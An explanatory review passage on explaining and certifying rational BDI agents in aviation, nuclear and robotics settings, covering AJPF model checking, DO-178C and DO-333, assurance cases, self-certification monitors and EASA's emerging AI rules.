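People often ask why a machine did one thing instead of another, and a program can answer by comparing the agent's plans. For example, the robot didn't call the lifter from square 1 because the guard on P4, the plan that leads to the call, requires the belief "human", which the agent did not have there. This answer comes from a record of the actual choice, unlike a language model's account of itself.

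*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) proposes a design for explaining a system's decisions to operators and regulators. All the system's information passes through a "Central Executive", which consists of a BDI agent and an Explainer that stores sensor data, beliefs and plan choices. In one example, a rover in a nuclear store abandons its trip to waypoint B and goes to C. When asked why, it replies that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B, and it could add a picture so that the operator can check.

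In the other example, an inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The Explainer has the agent try the instruction in a "dry run", without moving the rover. The agent finds that the plan can't run, and the Explainer reports that X is too close to a storage drum. The dry run would require a modified reasoning cycle, and it tests the instruction only against the agent's current beliefs. An inspector who wants to know that the rover will never choose to go to X therefore still needs AJPF.

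The architecture is a proposal, and nobody had implemented it when its designers wrote the paper. They cite three small studies with people, none of which tested this design:

| Study | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Broekens and colleagues | 30 | People often preferred explanations that gave the goal, but for some actions the enabling conditions helped |
| Stange and Kopp | 38 | People often preferred explanations that gave the goal, perhaps because these were longer and more detailed |
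| Taylor and colleagues | 16 | Interviews about what people in the nuclear sector would want to know |

These studies provide more evidence about what people like than about whether an explanation helps them notice a bad decision. Stange and Kopp's work also suggests that explanations can make up for mildly undesirable behaviour. This is useful if the robot was right and only looked odd, but an explanation might also lead an operator to forgive a mistake that needed correcting.

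### Can written rules capture what matters?

A critic could object that every system in this section relies on a list of relevant details fixed beforehand, while moral judgement often depends on noticing something that nobody listed. The "empty public road" might be the only way for an ambulance to reach a hospital, but the landing agent has no belief about ambulances, so it can't consider this or mention it in an explanation. Even good rules have such gaps. Collenette and colleagues point out that the Highway Code lets cars drive at night without headlights on a lit street, which would alarm other drivers.

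Defenders of explicit rules can reply that people can read and argue about them. For example, anyone who reads the taxi's property can see that it counts only damage to the vehicle, and can object before a car is on the road. A neural network trained on examples of good driving might have the same fault with no line of code that reveals it.

The smart home's developers, however, were specialists working with a model that had only two values, and they still didn't foresee that the system would choose not to evacuate the house. Engineers therefore need to read the rules and also check what follows from them in particular scenarios.

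The reply is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Explicit rules make mistakes easier to find and dispute, but they don't help a machine detect a detail its designers left out. They seem best suited to machines with few options and familiar risks, such as an aircraft choosing a landing site from a short list, and less suited to a care robot in someone's home.

Dennis and Fisher suggest a compromise for machines that adapt to their users. The machine would learn how its users rank their values, store the ranking as explicit rules, and recheck those rules against standard scenarios whenever the ranking changes. If a learned preference for saving electricity stopped a smart house from evacuating its occupants, the check would flag it. This is still only an idea, and it would catch only the conflicts that the standard scenarios include.

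## What evidence do certifiers accept, and where does agent verification fit?

Before letting a machine into service, a regulator has to accept an argument about the whole machine. A model-checking proof that the machine's agent follows certain rules, whether of ethics, traffic or airspace, can support only part of that argument.

### Who sets the requirements and who decides

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how the certification authority and the manufacturer divide the work of certifying a new type of aircraft. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. It consults the manufacturer and sets the "certification basis", which is the regulations that apply and any special conditions. The manufacturer proposes how it will comply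 and, with its suppliers, produces the evidence. The authority then decides whether to certify the aircraft.

Checking all this evidence takes many people, so the FAA approves engineers employed by the manufacturers to do much of the oversight. This looks like a conflict of interest, but Rushby notes the argument that insiders know their systems better than outside reviewers could.

The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software alone, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. A company that makes a rational agent could give its proofs to an aircraft manufacturer, but it could not sell the agent as certified.

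Nuclear regulation in Britain relies more on explicit arguments than aviation regulation does. Aviation standards list the evidence that a manufacturer must produce but usually leave out the reasoning. In the nuclear industry, the company that holds a site's licence writes a safety case (an assurance case about safety), and the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides whether it is adequate.

A safety case can be tailored to an unusual machine, which should help a company that wants to use a rational agent. But a bad argument can also be accepted. Rushby cites a review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, which found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

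### How DO-178C works

The main guidelines for aircraft software are called DO-178C. They date from 2012 and build on an earlier version, DO-178B. Software gets a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
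| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | Above 10⁻⁵ | 28 |

Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The objectives cover plans, requirements, reviews and tests, and developers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests. People outside the development team must do some of the work. The FAA accepts these guidelines as one way to gain approval, but not the only way.

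One level A objective is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every condition in a decision, testers must show that changing this condition alone can change the outcome. Take the unmanned aircraft's plan for requesting a taxi route, whose guard has three conditions. Four tests are enough:

| At the ramp | Has asked for clearance | Has received clearance | Does the plan apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
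| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Engineers would have to measure this coverage on the agent's plans. A tool that analyzed only the interpreter's Java code would miss the guards, because the interpreter reads the plans as data.

### What a proof can replace

DO-333 is the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. It changes some of the objectives so that developers can get "certification credit" for a proof, meaning the proof replaces some of the usual evidence. This was difficult under DO-178B because many of its objectives explicitly required tests.

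According to Rushby, a proof must meet two conditions to earn credit. The formal model must be conservative, so that it includes everything the real software could do. The analysis must also be sound, so it may raise false alarms but never misses an error.

AJPF runs the agent's own code, which makes it easier to argue that the model is conservative. But the verification environment is also a model, and it may leave out real possibilities, such as percepts that arrive while the agent is reasoning. Soundness also depends on AJPF's settings, some of which let it miss short-lived intentions.

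A proof can also replace less testing than it might seem. Rushby points out that MC/DC has at least three purposes:

- It makes developers test the code thoroughly.
- It forces them to write detailed requirements, because they have to derive the tests from the requirements.
- It exposes code that no test can reach.

An AJPF proof that the agent never taxies without clearance would cover the taxi rule more thoroughly than four tests could, but it would not reveal a plan that never runs. MC/DC testing of the *Safe-ROS* agent, whose proof may have been vacuous, would have required at least one run with an obstacle.

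Some tests must still run on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about a program doesn't show that the program works on that hardware. The Gwendolen interpreter and the Java virtual machine would also be on board, so both would need evidence of their own.

### Trusting the model checker

Engineers who rely on a tool may have to qualify it, which means showing the certification authority that it is trustworthy enough for the job. The standard of proof depends on the damage a faulty tool could do. Qualifying a compiler is very demanding because a faulty one can put an error into the software. The requirements are usually lighter for a checking tool, which can only fail to find an error, but DO-178C raises them if developers use the tool's results to justify skipping other checks.

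AJPF would fall under the stricter requirements if its proofs replaced tests. The programmer can confirm a violation that AJPF reports by replaying the run in the ordinary interpreter, but there is no run to replay when it reports success. Engineers could export the state graph and check it again with SPIN, but this would not reveal states that AJPF had failed to explore.

A cheaper option is to keep all the usual tests and use AJPF to find faults. The developers would get no certification credit for the proofs, but they could still catch problems like the unmanned aircraft's old fuel reading.

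### From correct software to rare failures

Regulations limit how often dangerous failures may happen, while DO-178C asks for evidence that the software is correct. Rushby connects the two using the idea of "perfect" software, which never causes a safety failure however long it runs. For software that responds to separate demands, such as a signal to shut down a reactor,

P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect)

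Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and set the first factor to 1. They then require random testing to show that the second factor is below a threshold, typically 10⁻³. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. If other evidence persuaded the regulators that the chance of imperfection was below 0.1, about 300 demands would be enough for the same overall result. In principle, a proof could provide that evidence and save a lot of testing.

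Aviation does the opposite and assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the whole case depends on the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby doubted that DO-178B reduces this chance to 10⁻⁹. Based on recorded incidents, he thought recent aircraft software might fail about once in 10⁷ hours or more often. He suggested that the guidelines might reduce the chance of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴, with extensive testing of whole aircraft making up some of the difference.

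Proving that an agent meets a requirement reduces the chance of imperfection only if the requirement is right. Rushby reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify an agent mainly by proving that it meets its specification, because aviation already seems to be good at making software meet its specification.

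Model checking can also help improve the requirements. Rushby mentions that the avionics company Rockwell Collins found it useful for checking software requirements against safety properties. In the satellite study, AJPF similarly exposed situations the programmers had not provided for. Improving requirements may be a better reason to use model checking on aircraft than replacing tests.

### A framework with three layers

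Most existing standards barely cover autonomy. In 2020, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues proposed a framework for certifying autonomous systems that splits a machine's behaviour into three layers. The "reactions" layer handles continuous control. The "rules" layer follows regulations in normal situations, and the "principles" layer decides what to do when the rules don't fit, such as whether a car may cross to the wrong side of the road to pass an obstacle. A rational agent can provide the upper two layers.

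| Layer | Example in aviation | Methods that people have used |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Testing, theorem proving, runtime verification, and model checking of simplified models |
| Rules | Rules of the Air | Model checking, theorem proving, runtime verification, testing, and tools that examine code without running it |
| Principles | Airmanship | Program model checking of rational agents, runtime monitors, and occasionally theorem proving |

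The team knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer. They described checking an aircraft's agent against the Rules of the Air as "necessary, though not sufficient".

They suggest working out what to verify by starting with how people get a licence for the same job. Engineers would look at what examiners test and take for granted, which laws apply, and what the controls assume about a human operator. The tests may have to change. A written exam works for pilots because they can't memorise every answer, but software could store all the answers without being able to use them.

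Regulators would have to be much more precise than they are now. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues want them to specify:

- the rules that the machine must obey, and when it may break them;
- the overall result that people expect, such as airspace without conflicts;
- the things it must never do, even if they would be obvious to a person;
- how much work it must handle, so that it cannot stay safe by doing nothing;
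- which of these requirements apply to which component.

Deciding when to break a rule can't be left to the programmers. Suppose a failing drone can either cross a forbidden boundary into an empty area or crash among people. The team expects a human operator to cross the boundary and warn air traffic control. An agent verified to obey a rule against crossing the boundary would make the wrong choice and crash among people.

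The framework helps match evidence to each part of a machine, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Even for railways, which are strictly regulated, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues say it is unclear how a train that decided for itself whether to enter a section of line could get approval. At present, trackside equipment or a control centre gives a train permission to enter.

### An assurance case for the taxi rule

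Take the claim that an unmanned aircraft never taxies before departure without permission. AJPF proved a statement about the agent's beliefs, so the argument needs two assumptions to connect those beliefs to the aerodrome:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| □(taxiing ⇒ B taxiing) | Assumption that the agent knows when the aircraft is taxiing |
| □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) | AJPF |
| □(B taxiClearanceGiven ⇒ clearance) | Assumption that the agent is right about the clearance |
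| □(taxiing ⇒ clearance) | Conclusion |

The logic is simple, but a certifier would need evidence for several other claims before accepting the conclusion:

| Claim | Evidence from the aircraft studies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The formula captures the legal rule | A published comparison of the rule, the formula and the assumptions | A regulator's agreement, and a requirement that the clearance covers the route |
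| The check was not vacuous | None in print | A run in which the agent believes it is taxiing |
| AJPF's answer is correct | AJPF found an error that the team had planted in an earlier agent | Tool qualification, since finding one error doesn't show that it finds them all |
| The agent is right about the clearance | An assumption | Tests of the radio link and of the software that interprets messages |
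| The agent knows when the aircraft is taxiing | An assumption | Evidence that the aircraft cannot roll without the agent noticing, for example if a brake fails |
| The aircraft's computer runs the agent as AJPF did | Flights in a simulator | Tests on that computer, and evidence for the interpreter and the virtual machine |

Getting the clearance right may be hard. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes an experimental taxiing system that is the subject of a partnership between Boeing and EASA. The system would receive clearances by ordinary radio, repeat each one to the controller, plan a route and drive the aircraft along it.

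Suppose such a system wrongly detects a clearance once in every 10,000 requests, and a fleet makes 1,000 departures a day. An aircraft would taxi without permission about once every ten days, even though the AJPF formula would hold each time. If controllers notice 99 per cent of these mistakes when the system repeats the message, this would happen about once every 1,000 days. Most of the safety in this example comes from the radio procedure, and the improvement does not depend on the proof about the agent.

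The controller might also cancel a clearance. If the agent does not delete its old belief, it could taxi without permission and still satisfy the formula. Engineers could catch this by checking a second requirement, that the agent stops believing it has clearance once it receives a cancellation. But the assurance case would still need a limit on the delay, which AJPF can't check.

Without the proof, somebody would have to argue from tests that the agent never ignores a missing clearance, so the proof matters more to the case than it appears to in the table.

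### Machines that check their own certification

An assurance case describes a machine as it was when the authority approved it. In 2018, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed "self-certification", in which the machine would keep checking whether it was still within the limits of its certificate. If it was about to leave those limits, it would act to stop the problem getting worse, and people, not the machine, would decide whether to certify it again.

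The agent uses four models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification, and the self-model describes what each component should be able to do. The other two cover the machine's tasks and its communication with people. Runtime monitors compare the machine's behaviour with the safety model and report problems to the agent. For example, if a sensor should send 20 updates a second and sends only 10, the agent can conclude that it is faulty and stop relying on it. The fault is harder to detect if the sensor sends wrong values at the right rate.

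Keeping the assurance case itself up to date, as Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed, is a related task for engineers.

One objection is that the checker must also be trustworthy, and the proposal's own example illustrates this. An unmanned aircraft has to send its status to the ground at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The self-model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive:

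working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user))

When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers from "not working" that the aircraft can't send. This does not follow, because an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as "not working". The agent in the example may discover that sending still works and carry on, whereas an agent that relied on the monitor alone might make an unnecessary emergency landing.

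Fisher, Collins and colleagues reply that a monitor is usually simpler than the machine it watches, so engineers can verify it formally. Rushby adds that if the main system fails dangerously once in 10⁵ hours and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the estimated rate of undetected failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour, even if an imperfect monitor misses every failure. Rushby warns that false alarms need a separate analysis.

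This is a good answer to worries about programming errors in the monitor. It is less convincing if the safety model leaves out a hazard, because even a correctly programmed monitor would not check for it. Engineers would at first write the monitors by hand from large, informal safety cases, so omissions seem likely.

### Standards and regulation in late 2026

EASA is developing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation, but most of this work is still in draft. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels of AI, from level 0, where AI only helps to collect and analyse information, to level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention. An aircraft would probably be at level 2 if it followed its agent's decisions under a remote pilot's supervision, and at level 3 if it flew without supervision.

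In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to EASA's consultation page, the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

A separate guidance paper may matter more for rational agents. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that covers level 3 and symbolic AI for the first time, with comments open until 12 August. Symbolic AI uses explicit facts and rules, so the guidance may well apply to BDI agents. EASA's conference paper doesn't mention formal methods, but it is only a short summary.

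The conference paper discusses when organisations should have to qualify AI tools. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, qualification may not be necessary. On this principle, a developer might use an unqualified language model to draft an agent's plans and then check them with other methods. But if the developer used AJPF to check them, they would need good reason to trust it.

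SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need to cover. The committee then drafted one, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

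| Document | Status | Binding? | Relevance to a verified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Published | No, but authorities accept them as a means of compliance | Allow credit for formal methods |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | No | Would set general requirements for trustworthy AI |
| EASA's 2026 guidance paper | Draft | No | Covers symbolic AI and level 3 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No | Covers machine learning |
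| IEEE 7009-2024 | Published | No, unless a regulator or contract requires it | Covers fail-safe design of autonomous systems |
| IEC 61508 | Published | No, unless a regulator or contract requires it | Recommends formal methods at all but the lowest safety level |

ED-324 may be of little use to a developer whose agent contains no learned components. Such an agent is closer to conventional software, so DO-178C and DO-333 look more suitable. A machine that combines the agent with a neural network for recognising obstacles would probably need evidence under ED-324 for the network and under DO-178C and DO-333 for the agent.

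Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, so its Civil Aviation Authority makes its own decisions. A manufacturer that wants to fly the same aircraft in Britain and the EU has to satisfy both authorities.

### Has a regulator certified a machine this way?

None of the main AJPF projects reports a certified machine. Their aircraft, satellites and robots ran only in simulation or in laboratories. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that regulators were unlikely to certify the kinds of autonomous system they discussed, though this might change.

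Aviation companies do not usually release their internal certification data, so an unpublished case may exist. But these projects include no public precedent that a developer could show to a regulator.

A small safety agent that can only stop a machine might be the easiest kind of agent to certify, because it would have few requirements and the developer could keep the usual tests alongside the proof. An agent that chose between several responses would be harder. But a regulator would probably find a simple hardware cut-off easier to approve than either agent.
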